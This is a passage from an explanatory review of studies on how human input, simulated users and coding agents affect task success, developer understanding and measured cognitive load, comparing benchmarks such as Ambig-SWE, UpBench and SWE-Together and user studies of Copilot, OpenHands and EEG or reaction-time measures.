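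The answers can only help TiCoder choose among programs the model has already written. In 100 attempts per problem, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct program for 87% of the problems in one set. After five answers, TiCoder's first choice was correct for 84%, so further questions could improve the result only slightly.

Filling in outputs worked better than confirming or rejecting them in the simulation, but the human participants did better when they only confirmed or rejected them. With 15 people, that difference could be chance, but their mistakes suggest a reason for it. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The simulated answers come from the reference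 solution and contain no such mistakes, so the simulation overstated the value of the more demanding input.

### Answering the agent's questions

A person who answers questions can supply information that none of the agent's programs contain. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested this on 500 real problem reports from Python projects. They renamed the benchmark Ambig-SWE when ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026. The model GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary that deliberately left out the details needed for a solution. Agents then worked under three conditions:

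- the full report, with no questions allowed
- the summary, with no questions allowed
- the summary, with a simulated user who had the full report and answered questions

GPT-4o also played the user. It was told to answer only from the material it had, and otherwise to say that it did not have the information. In the third condition, the agents had to ask questions but could contact the user at most three times.

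Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8% of the problems when it could ask questions, which was 74% more than it solved from the summary alone and nearly 80% of what it solved from the full report. These figures imply rates of roughly 15% for the summary and 34% for the full report, so asking questions recovered about three-fifths of the performance lost by shortening the report.

The conversations show what information the agents lacked. One summary mentioned a method that failed on a certain type of input without naming the method. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method, and the simulated user named it. Agents sometimes also asked which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations for only 9% of the problems, but it solved 60% of those and 38% of the rest. The locations may not have caused the difference, because the agent decided when to ask and may have asked about different kinds of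 problems. Giving agents the locations for a random half of the problems would test whether they did.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave the simulated user the list of files to change, which was missing from the full report. The third condition therefore tests the effect of a slightly better-informed user as well as the agent's ability to recover missing details.

In a separate test, agents received either a full report or a summary and decided whether to ask questions. When the prompt didn't mention questions, they almost never asked any. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right decision 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it scored 50%, the same as guessing. An agent may therefore never ask a question whose answer would help it, and an experiment that requires questions can't detect this weakness.

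When agents were required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked six per problem on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, although they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to read the code first and ask only about what it could not find there. A real user would probably prefer fewer questions, but answering two more takes a simulated user no effort.

### Commenting on a failed attempt

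UpBench gives the person a larger role and uses real experts. These freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each of its 322 Upwork jobs, such as the required file format or the number of recommendations in a report. They marked the agent's work against each criterion and explained the faults. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important.

Yi and colleagues found that feedback rescued about one in five of the failed jobs that the agents retried. The software category, which covers web, mobile and other software development, had higher completion rates than the benchmark as a whole:

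| Model | Failed jobs rescued | Software jobs, first attempt | Software jobs, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 53% | 63% |

The software percentages are consistent with a total of 19 jobs. If so, feedback turned three failed jobs into successes for Claude, three for Gemini and two for GPT-5. With 19 jobs, one more success would change a completion rate by about five points, so the sample is too small to show whether feedback helps more with software than with other work. The jobs were also simple and fixed-price, with clear requirements.

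Some of the rescued jobs might have succeeded on a second attempt without feedback, just as extra attempts slightly raised the agent's score in CentaurEval. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a second attempt without feedback, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from trying again.

The comments also drew on the same criteria that decided whether the second attempt passed, so they matched the scoring unusually well. A client who says only that a page "feels wrong" gives the agent much less information about what to fix.

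Yi and colleagues provide a formula for deciding whether feedback is worth its cost:

break-even value = extra cost / increase in the success rate

Feedback raised Claude's overall completion rate by 11.5 percentage points. At a hypothetical average cost of $10 per job, feedback would be worth paying for only if a completed job was worth more than about $87 ($10 divided by 0.115).

### Correcting the agent during the work

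Users of coding agents can also step in repeatedly to add requirements or object to what the agent has done. A benchmark can include such conversations with real users, simulated users or both. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for testing human-agent teams, has a web application for real users and a simulated version in which a language model plays the user and is given task information hidden from the agent.

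*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent coding benchmark, reconstructs 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model takes the developer's role, using an account of what the developer wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, it either sends a message or stays silent. The benchmark does not simply replay the developer's messages because a new agent might not make the mistake that a message corrects.

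Wu and colleagues score the finished code and also measure how much correction the agent needed:

user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

The simulated user can correct the agent by saying that something is wrong, or nudge it by only hinting at the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of its runs, with an average correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, succeeded in 40%, with a score of 2.17. Across the models, success rate and correction score had a correlation of −0.92. Part of this correlation comes from the benchmark's design, because the simulated user comments on the kinds of fault that also lower the final score.

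### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real developer 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Although the simulated messages looked human, they may still differ from what that developer would have said, which could change the agent's result.

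Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested more directly how closely simulated developer replies match real ones, using 89 recorded sessions. They gave several simulators the conversation up to each developer reply and had them write the next one, which an AI judge compared with the real reply. Their own simulator scored 53 out of 100 for similarity and SWE-Together's scored 51. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, these scores fell to 45 and 40.

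They also ran each session with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the developer had objected to and one that avoided them. A realistic simulated user should make the second agent look better. The second agent won 66% of the comparisons with the simulator from Kim and colleagues, counting ties as half a win. It won 56% with SWE-Together's simulator, which was not significantly better than chance.

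The two simulators tended to make different mistakes. In 96% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real developer had stepped in. Kim and colleagues' simulator did this in only 6% of its replays, but in 52% it requested work that the developer had not asked for. A language model labeled these mistakes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference in how often the simulators failed to step in. SWE-Together's simulator could therefore pass for human in the annotators' test and still leave out interventions that matter.

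The largest comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 tasks about flights and shopping, and 31 simulated customers then did the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers tended to give more information at once and complain less than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

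An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on shopping tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. Some of that difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. This explanation works less well for the moderate tasks, where the success rate was 60% in simulation and 39% with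 people.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. In coding, a simulated user that answers every question clearly would make an agent look too good, while one that fails to object to a mistake could make it look worse than it would with an attentive developer. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

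### What a graded series can reveal

Each of these designs covers only part of the range between no help and free collaboration. Their results cannot form a single scale, because they use different tasks, models and scoring rules. A graded series would give the same agent the same tasks and add one kind of human input at a time. In this invented example, the times are averages per task:

| What the person may do | Pass rate | Person's time | Gain per extra minute |
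|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0 minutes | |
| Answer one question | 10% | 1 minute | 7 points |
| Also suggest an algorithm | 18% | 4 minutes | 2.7 points |
| Collaborate freely | 31% | 43 minutes | 0.3 points |

The pass rates show what the agent lacked. A large rise after one answer would suggest that it was missing a fact, while a large rise after it was given the algorithm would suggest that it had trouble planning. If most of the gain came only with free collaboration, the person's continued checking might explain it.

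In 43 minutes, a programmer could collaborate freely on one task and raise its chance of success by 28 percentage points, or answer one question on each of 43 tasks and expect about three more successes in total. Answering single questions is clearly better for a long list of small jobs, but free collaboration may still be right when one particular program has to work.

### Why simulated users cannot measure human effort

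Simulated users could help estimate the pass rates in such a series, at least where the agent mainly needs a fact. They can't show how much time a real user would spend, because a language model replies within seconds, often from a document that already contains the answer. A real user may have to remember the answer, search for it or ask a colleague. Sometimes the answer depends on a decision nobody has made yet, and making that decision is most of the work.

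Some benchmarks use the number of messages as a substitute for effort. Kim and colleagues multiply the share of goals that an agent achieves by this ratio:

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five further messages and the simulated user sent two, adding one to each count gives a ratio of 6/3, which doubles the agent's score. In the comparison of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved almost the same share of goals, 65.3% and 65.1%. Opus scored higher overall, 81.6 against 78.0, and needed an average of 6.4 messages, compared with 6.7 for Sonnet.

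Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this count only approximates the effort of reading and writing. Telling an agent to continue may take two seconds or follow twenty minutes of review. A developer who checks a long program and finds nothing wrong may send no message, so the count misses work that many developers find demanding. SWE-Together's correction score has the same limitation.

A language model could also fill in NASA-TLX, but its ratings would only be a prediction of what people might report.

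TiCoder shows that people can feel less load even when they have to give more replies. Participants who confirmed or rejected tests had to answer two questions per task that the control condition did not include, yet they reported a load of 28, compared with 45 in the control condition.

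## A coding agent compared with a code assistant

Researchers can also vary how much the AI does by itself while letting people work as they like. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, a code assistant, with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Participants had an AI in both conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of a more autonomous tool, not of having AI at all.

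The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. They spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Copilot suggested code as they typed, and it answered questions in a chat panel. OpenHands could edit several files, run commands, browse the web and revise its own work.

### Tasks that the agent had failed alone

Each participant did one type of task with both tools. There were three types, with two tasks in each:

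- **Data analysis.** One task was to collect at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and analyse the prices. These tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, coding and other tools.
- **Bug fixing.** In one task, a program crashed if the commands in a data file were not in capital letters. These tasks came from SWE-Bench.
- **New features.** Chen and colleagues wrote these tasks themselves. One was to add a dark mode to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts.

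Chen and colleagues chose problems from GAIA and SWE-Bench that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation. This resembles CentaurEval's screening but is much looser, because an agent that solves a problem half the time will often fail it in a single evaluation. They also added new requirements to the GAIA questions, so the earlier failures were on slightly different tasks.

This selection should not have favoured OpenHands over Copilot, because OpenHands was the tool known to have failed, but it makes the successes harder to interpret. Participants typically began by copying the task description into the chat, and OpenHands might have solved some tasks from that message alone. The experiment did not test the agent alone, so the number of such tasks is unknown.

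### More correct solutions in less of the user's time

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 5 of 20 (25%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

(The counts follow from the published percentages and standard errors.)

Correctness was 35 percentage points higher with OpenHands, though Chen and colleagues describe this as a 35% increase. Participants solved more than twice as many tasks with OpenHands. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) in a model that adjusted for the task.

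That model did not link each participant's two attempts. The gain is large, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many people succeeded with both tools. If all five people who succeeded with Copilot also succeeded with OpenHands, seven people did better with the agent and none did worse, and a paired sign test gives p = 0.016. If those five all failed with OpenHands, 12 people did better with the agent and five did worse, and p rises to 0.14.

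The halved user time needs more caution because Chen and colleagues measured time differently for the two tools. With Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish. With OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent's rounds of work, when the user was reading the output and writing a message. The agent's own work took about another 15 minutes. A developer saves time only if they can do something useful during those minutes, and one participant described "just kind of sitting there".

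The averages also include only correct solutions, and the two tools' successes came from different mixes of tasks. Nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot, so its average comes entirely from bug fixes and new features. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.01 for the difference in user time, but the published averages and standard errors alone give a p-value of about 0.1. Adjusting for the tasks might explain the lower figure.

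Recordings and logs show that setup took some of the time when participants used Copilot. They had to install the right version of Python and the necessary packages themselves, which took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands usually did this without being asked. Participants also asked OpenHands to run and test its code, while with Copilot they always ran the code themselves.

### Lower reported load and weaker reported understanding

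After using both tools, participants rated their agreement with statements comparing them, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral. They agreed that they experienced less cognitive load with OpenHands than with Copilot, with an average rating of 3.95, significantly above neutral (p = 0.0006). They agreed more strongly that OpenHands let them accomplish new tasks, with an average of 4.25 (p = 0.0013).

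Participants were also asked whether they agreed that they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands's. 55% agreed, but the average response was not significantly different from neutral (p = 0.07). Participants also had no clear preference on speed, satisfaction or staying "in the flow". They tended to prefer Copilot for future use (p = 0.04), even though they had solved fewer tasks with it.

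A single comparative statement is an even rougher measure of load than CentaurEval's effort ratings, because it does not show how much easier a tool felt. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This would exaggerate both the lower load with OpenHands and the better understanding with Copilot, because those were the results the statements described. This tendency probably does not explain the whole load result, since participants did not agree as clearly with similar statements that OpenHands was faster or kept them more in the flow.

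The ratings of understanding are even weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether participants could explain or change the code. Copilot's output may have seemed clearer only because it came in smaller pieces.

### Other differences between the two tools

The two conditions differed in the underlying model as well as in how much the AI could do by itself. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between that model, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini for the chat. These models were broadly comparable, but some of the gain could come from a better model for a particular task rather than from the AI's greater autonomy.

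Copilot's chat panel also had an agent mode, which could choose files to edit and propose commands for the user to approve. Participants were free to choose their mode, and any who used agent mode would have made the two conditions more alike, which would probably have reduced the measured difference.

The working environment differed too. OpenHands ran in a web application the researchers had prepared, while participants used Copilot on their own computers. Some of the trouble with installing Python may therefore have come from those computers rather than from Copilot's lack of autonomy. Running both tools in the same prepared environment would separate the two explanations.

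Participants timed themselves, and nobody was there to enforce the time limit or stop them from getting other help. They did record their screens while using Copilot, and the web application logged their work with OpenHands. Three of the four researchers, Valerie Chen, Robert Brennan and Graham Neubig, were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. These affiliations don't invalidate the results, but they make independent replication more valuable.

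The experiment also didn't test people working alone, so it can't measure augmentation or synergy. For example, if people would have solved 10% of the tasks alone, both tools helped them, but if they would have solved 40%, Copilot made them do worse.

Chen and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2025, and both tools have changed a great deal since. More capable agents would probably solve more of these tasks alone. The effect on users is harder to predict, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes but also gives people less reason to read its code.

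### Comparing two modes of the same product

A later experiment avoided some of these problems by comparing two modes of Copilot. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on an unfamiliar codebase with Copilot Ask, which answers questions, and with Copilot Agent. The agent reduced average completion time by 61.7% and NASA-TLX workload by 57.4%, but did not significantly improve correctness.

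The lower workload agrees with the ratings in Chen and colleagues' study and was measured with a fuller questionnaire. The results for correctness may differ because of the tasks. An agent has more room to improve correctness if people usually fail with an assistant, as they did in the earlier study. On easier tasks, an agent may only help people finish sooner. Appelt and Glauben also found that developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision.

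Studies do not all agree on cognitive load. In *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering*, Aribe and Labastida (2026) asked 30 people to program without AI, with Copilot, and by describing what they wanted to a chatbot. They describe the workload with the chatbot as moderate, at 55.5 on NASA-TLX, because participants spent less effort on syntax but more on phrasing their requests. However, the chatbot was not a true agent, and the study was less tightly controlled. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured load with brain signals and found it was higher with an agent than with a chat assistant.

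### Testing whether people understand their code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding directly. The researchers randomly gave computer science students either an agent or a chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1, and analysed the results of 54 students. The agent edited the student's files. The chatbot could not see those files and gave only short explanations or general examples of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. This chatbot is much more restricted than Copilot, and the study is closer to a comparison of letting an AI write the code with writing it yourself with some help.

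The students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. In the game, two players take turns placing two symbols each on a board of 25 squares, and the first to fill a row or column wins. Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

The students then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, during which they could see only the snippets included in the questions. A language model wrote the questions by filling in templates with parts of each student's code.

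| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

Agent users and assistant users differed most in recognising their own code. Each of these questions showed two snippets that did the same thing, so guessing would score 50%, and agent users did only slightly better than that. But a programmer can understand how a program works without remembering which of two equivalent versions it contains. The questions about purpose are better evidence of weaker understanding, and agent users did clearly worse on those too.

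The groups scored almost the same on questions about predicting the effect of a change, which is probably closest to what a programmer needs when maintaining software. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got about a quarter of them wrong, so a difference could have appeared.

The amount of code may also have affected the results. The agent users' JavaScript files, which contained most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. A longer program is harder to remember, whoever wrote it. Balepur and colleagues found that the completeness of the game did not explain the difference in scores, but a game's completeness is not the same as the length of its code.

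In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their games, such as a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone now used the restricted chatbot. Students who had previously used the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the study can't show which group was better prepared.

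Balepur and colleagues estimate that two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Starting with more complete games was associated with a gain of about 18 points for agent users, and their weaker comprehension with a loss of about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well students understood their code. Students who paid more attention may have both understood more and extended their games better.

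Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another request. Careful review may help, but this comparison can't establish that, because only seven students reviewed file by file and they already knew more about web programming.

The students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores. This is some evidence that the participants in Chen and colleagues' study who said they understood the agent's output less well were right, although individual ratings can still be quite wrong.

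Agent users also spent less time on the game before the test. In practice, they could use the time they saved to read the code. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving a random half of the agent users extra time to study their programs before the questions. If that half's scores caught up with those of the assistant users, developers could choose to make up for their weaker understanding by studying the code, but the agent would then save them less time.

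### How much understanding people lose compared with no AI

Balepur and colleagues did not include anyone working without AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared work with and without AI, though its AI was a chat assistant rather than an agent. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java program alone and another with the assistant. The researchers then planted four errors in each program and five in a program the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

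| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's. They found 80% of the errors in the AI-assisted code and 88.5% in their own, which, at four errors per program, means about one extra missed error for every three programs. The assistant reduced the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. The ten minutes saved outweigh the extra half minute spent searching for errors, unless a missed error is serious.

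Each program was a single method, and some participants expected a wider gap with larger programs. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task also understood their code significantly less well. An agent makes it easier to work this way, so the loss of understanding with an agent could be larger than the one Oertel and colleagues measured. Measuring it would require giving the same test to three groups, one working alone, one with an assistant and one with an agent.

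## Measuring mental load with brain signals, reaction times and wearables

Students in Chen and colleagues' study said using an agent took less mental effort than using Copilot, but Schutz and colleagues recorded higher load with an agent than with a chat assistant. Results from other recent studies also conflict. Students reacted more slowly when they read code with an AI, while brain signals suggested lower load when students wrote code with one. Professional developers rated their AI-supported tasks as more demanding than their other tasks, although they generally said AI reduced their effort.

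### How the instruments work

The six NASA-TLX scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful the person felt. Researchers often average them into one score. Using this score assumes that people notice their load, remember it afterward and use the scales in similar ways. The average can also fall when mental demand hasn't changed. In the evaluation of *AgentStepper* (2026), a tool for debugging coding agents, participants with the tool reported a lower workload, and the biggest differences were in frustration and how successful they felt. The study left out physical demand because participants sat at computers, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with scores from all six scales.

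A detection-response task measures how much attention a person has to spare. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they feel it. When the main task takes more attention, they press later or not at all. Researchers have mostly used this method to study distracted drivers. The method assumes that people respond slowly because the main task is taking their attention, not because their hands are occupied.

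Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. When working memory is busy, the theta rhythm (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) tends to get stronger at the front of the head, and the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 13) tends to get weaker further back, over the parietal area. Researchers therefore divide one by the other:

I = frontal theta power / parietal alpha power

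Schutz and colleagues compared this ratio during work with the same person's ratio at rest:

load = ln(I during work / I at rest)

ln is the natural logarithm. A load of 0 means the ratio is the same as at rest, and a load of 0.69 means it has doubled. The method assumes that mental work causes the change, but eye movements, muscle tension and poor scalp contact also affect the recording, and filtering removes only some of this interference.

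Eye trackers record where the eyes pause, for how long, and how often the person blinks. Longer pauses can mean something is hard to understand. People tend to blink less when they read demanding material on a screen, but more under higher load in physical or listening tasks. A blink rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the person was doing.

Skin conductance rises with sweating and reflects arousal, which can come from concentration, stress or surprise. Mental effort tends to make the intervals between heartbeats more even, which researchers measure as lower heart rate variability. A wristband can record both signals for days, but movement, emotion and room temperature also affect them.

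### An agent compared with a chat assistant

Schutz and colleagues recorded EEG from 11 students, each of whom worked for 20 minutes with Copilot Chat and 20 minutes with an agent in the code editor Cursor. The chat assistant proposed changes that students applied themselves, while the agent edited the files directly. Students worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application in the other. The median load was higher with the agent on both kinds of project:

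| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The ratio of theta to alpha, converted back from logarithms, was about 31% higher with the agent on students' own projects and 27% higher on unfamiliar code.

The tools differed most while students wrote prompts (0.81 with the agent, 0.39 with the chat assistant) and while they looked at the running program (0.74 and 0.45). They differed little while students read the AI's output (0.56 and 0.49). Students asked the agent for larger changes, described them in more detail, and usually checked the result by using the program rather than reading the code. Describing a whole change and judging it without reading the code may well be harder than applying one small suggestion at a time.

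However, the two figures in each row of the table come from different people. Five students used the chat assistant on unfamiliar code and the agent on their own project, and the other six did the reverse. The 0.94 figure comes from only three students, because the headset recorded no usable signal in two sessions.

Comparing each group with itself gives a less consistent picture. In the first group, the median load rose from 0.25 with the chat assistant to 0.94 with the agent. In the second, it fell from 0.67 to 0.49. If the effects of the tool and the project simply add up, the agent's effect is the average of these two changes:

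(0.69 − 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.26

The effect of working on one's own project is larger:

(0.69 + 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.44

This rough calculation from medians suggests that the project mattered more than the tool. Schutz and colleagues did not test the differences in load statistically, and with so few people in each combination, chance could explain them. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether either tool made programming more or less demanding.

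### Slower reactions while reading code

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) did include work without AI. Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs, three with the chatbot Gemini available and three without. They had up to six minutes per program, depending on its length. They then answered four questions about each program without AI but with the code still visible. The vibration test ran during both the reading and the quiz.

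Students reacted 11.2% more slowly overall when they had used AI. The slowdown was 12.7% during the reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when they no longer had the chatbot. NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and quiz scores were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. The quiz was too easy to test understanding well, since students got full marks on more than half the programs.

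White and colleagues removed all presses made while students were typing, because typing a prompt could delay a press by keeping the hands busy. Including those presses would have raised the overall difference to 13.5%. Students still had to turn to a second screen to use the chatbot, which may have slowed them in a way an assistant inside the code editor would not. Half of them said they never or rarely used language models, so practice might reduce the difference.

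Neither typing nor the second screen can explain the slower reactions during the quiz. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on AI understood the code less well, so answering questions took more effort. Alternatively, these students may have put off some of the reading. About a quarter of students said they let the AI's explanation replace reading the code, and the quiz may have been the first time they looked at the code closely. Eye tracking could test this by showing how much of each program students had read before the quiz.

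White and colleagues conclude that developers do not accurately perceive the mental resources they spend on AI tools, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The analysis used 8,048 button presses but only about 120 questionnaires (six from each student), so it could detect a much smaller change in reactions than in ratings. With so few ratings, it may have missed a real increase. The ratings also don't show that the work felt easier with AI, despite the paper's title.

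A fairer test of the gap between felt and measured load would include a task that everyone agrees is harder. Suppose the harder task slowed reactions by 11% and raised NASA-TLX ratings by ten points. If AI slowed reactions just as much but left the ratings unchanged, and the sample was large enough to rule out a ten-point rise, people would be overlooking some of the load that AI adds.

### Signs of lower load when writing code

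In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) found signs of the opposite effect. Sixty students at universities in Bari and Copenhagen each wrote two Java programs from diagrams, one with ChatGPT and one without. They had 20 minutes for each program. The researchers recorded EEG and eye movements at both sites, but skin conductance and heart activity only in Bari.

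Of the ten signals they analysed, two differed between the conditions:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio | Lower with AI (p = 0.04) | No clear difference (p = 0.79) |
| Blink rate | No clear difference (p = 0.87) | Higher with AI (p < 0.01) |

A lower ratio and more frequent blinking both fit a lower mental load. Burelli and colleagues suggest that students were less mentally engaged when using AI because they left part of the work to ChatGPT.

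The evidence for this is modest. Each difference appeared in only one of the two tasks, and the researchers had not preregistered blink rate as a measure. A student who stops typing to wait for ChatGPT might also blink more without thinking any less. The stronger evidence comes from comparing each student's theta/alpha ratio with and without AI across both tasks. The ratio was lower with AI (p = 0.01), but the AI condition and task order together explained only about 2% of its variation.

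No student submitted a program that compiled and passed the prepared tests, so the researchers awarded points for the parts implemented correctly. Every student used the full 20 minutes. The study therefore measured load during unfinished work with a fairly weak model (GPT-4o mini). Load may differ when an AI produces a working program and the person only has to check it.

Skin conductance and heart rate variability were no different when people programmed with AI than when they programmed without it. But skin conductance was related to code quality only without AI. Researchers have mostly validated skin conductance as a measure of effort on people programming alone, so it may not be reliable for people programming with AI.

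Students who reported high physical demand on the NASA-TLX questionnaire wrote worse code when working without AI, but not when working with it. No other NASA-TLX scale showed such a difference. Physical demand is hard to interpret for someone sitting at a desk, and some students may have used that scale to report tiredness or tension.

### Load during ordinary work

Laboratory tasks are short, and the researcher decides when people may use AI. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) instead followed 21 professional developers at the software company SAP for four days of normal work. The developers wore a wristband, logged each task and whether they had used AI, and rated the task's cognitive load from 1 to 7. They logged 382 tasks, which lasted about 50 minutes on average.

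Developers rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjustment for task length and main activity (development, collaboration or other). The difference between development and collaboration tasks was smaller, at about 0.6 points.

Developers chose when to use AI and may have used it for their harder tasks, so this difference doesn't mean that AI added a point of load. Suppose a developer would rate the load of a difficult bug as 6 without AI and 5 with it, and the load of a routine change as 4 without AI. If the developer uses AI only for the bug, the AI task will be rated one point higher than the other task, even though AI reduced its load by one point. The three broad categories of work can't correct for this, since both tasks count as development.

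Selection could also explain why these ratings seem to contradict a separate part of the study, in which the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort than working without it. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that overall impressions depend too much on recent or memorable experiences. That may be true, but the two questions also involve different comparisons. Someone judging AI in general probably imagines doing the same work without it, while the ratings compare AI tasks with whatever else the developer did that week. Randomly choosing which tasks developers may do with AI would show whether AI itself raises the ratings.

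*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey in which half of the 203 respondents said that agents reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These answers are compatible because supervision can be demanding and still take less effort than writing all the code.

Once the analysis accounted for AI use, the type of task and its length, all the wristband signals together explained only about two percentage points more of the variation in ratings. Neither heart activity nor skin conductance helped to explain the ratings. Steadier skin temperature went with slightly higher load, perhaps because people sit still when they concentrate. Movement spoiled many recordings, leaving usable heart data for 263 of the 382 tasks.

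These results show that a company could not use such a wristband to work out how demanding its developers find a task. The wristbands may still have detected mental load that the developers overlooked, since they were compared only with the developers' own ratings. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues advise against using the data to assess individual employees.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Comparison | Measured during the work | Rated by participants |
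|---|---|---|---|
| Schutz and colleagues | Agent or chat assistant | Higher load with the agent | No load ratings |
| White and colleagues | Reading code with or without AI | Higher load with AI | No clear difference |
| Burelli and colleagues | Writing code with or without AI | Signs of lower load with AI | Not compared between conditions |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | Everyday tasks with or without AI | Not compared between conditions | Higher load with AI |

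Some of the findings that seem to conflict are compatible. Schutz and colleagues found a higher theta/alpha ratio with an agent than with a chat assistant, while Burelli and colleagues found a lower one with a chatbot than without AI. Both findings would be correct if an agent were more demanding than a chatbot but less demanding than working without AI.

The results from White and Burelli are harder to reconcile, since both teams compared a chatbot with no AI. The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differed. Students who had to write a program could leave some of the writing to ChatGPT, while students preparing for a quiz still had to understand the code, so Gemini gave them a second thing to read and judge. But the teams also used different instruments, which could explain the results instead. An experiment could settle this by having the same people read and write code, with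 and without AI, while recording both EEG and reaction times.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Schutz and colleagues found the largest difference between their tools while students were writing prompts. White and colleagues had good reason to remove the presses made during typing, but their figure therefore leaves out what may be one of the most demanding parts of working with AI. Students completed the NASA-TLX after the quiz, so they may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading.

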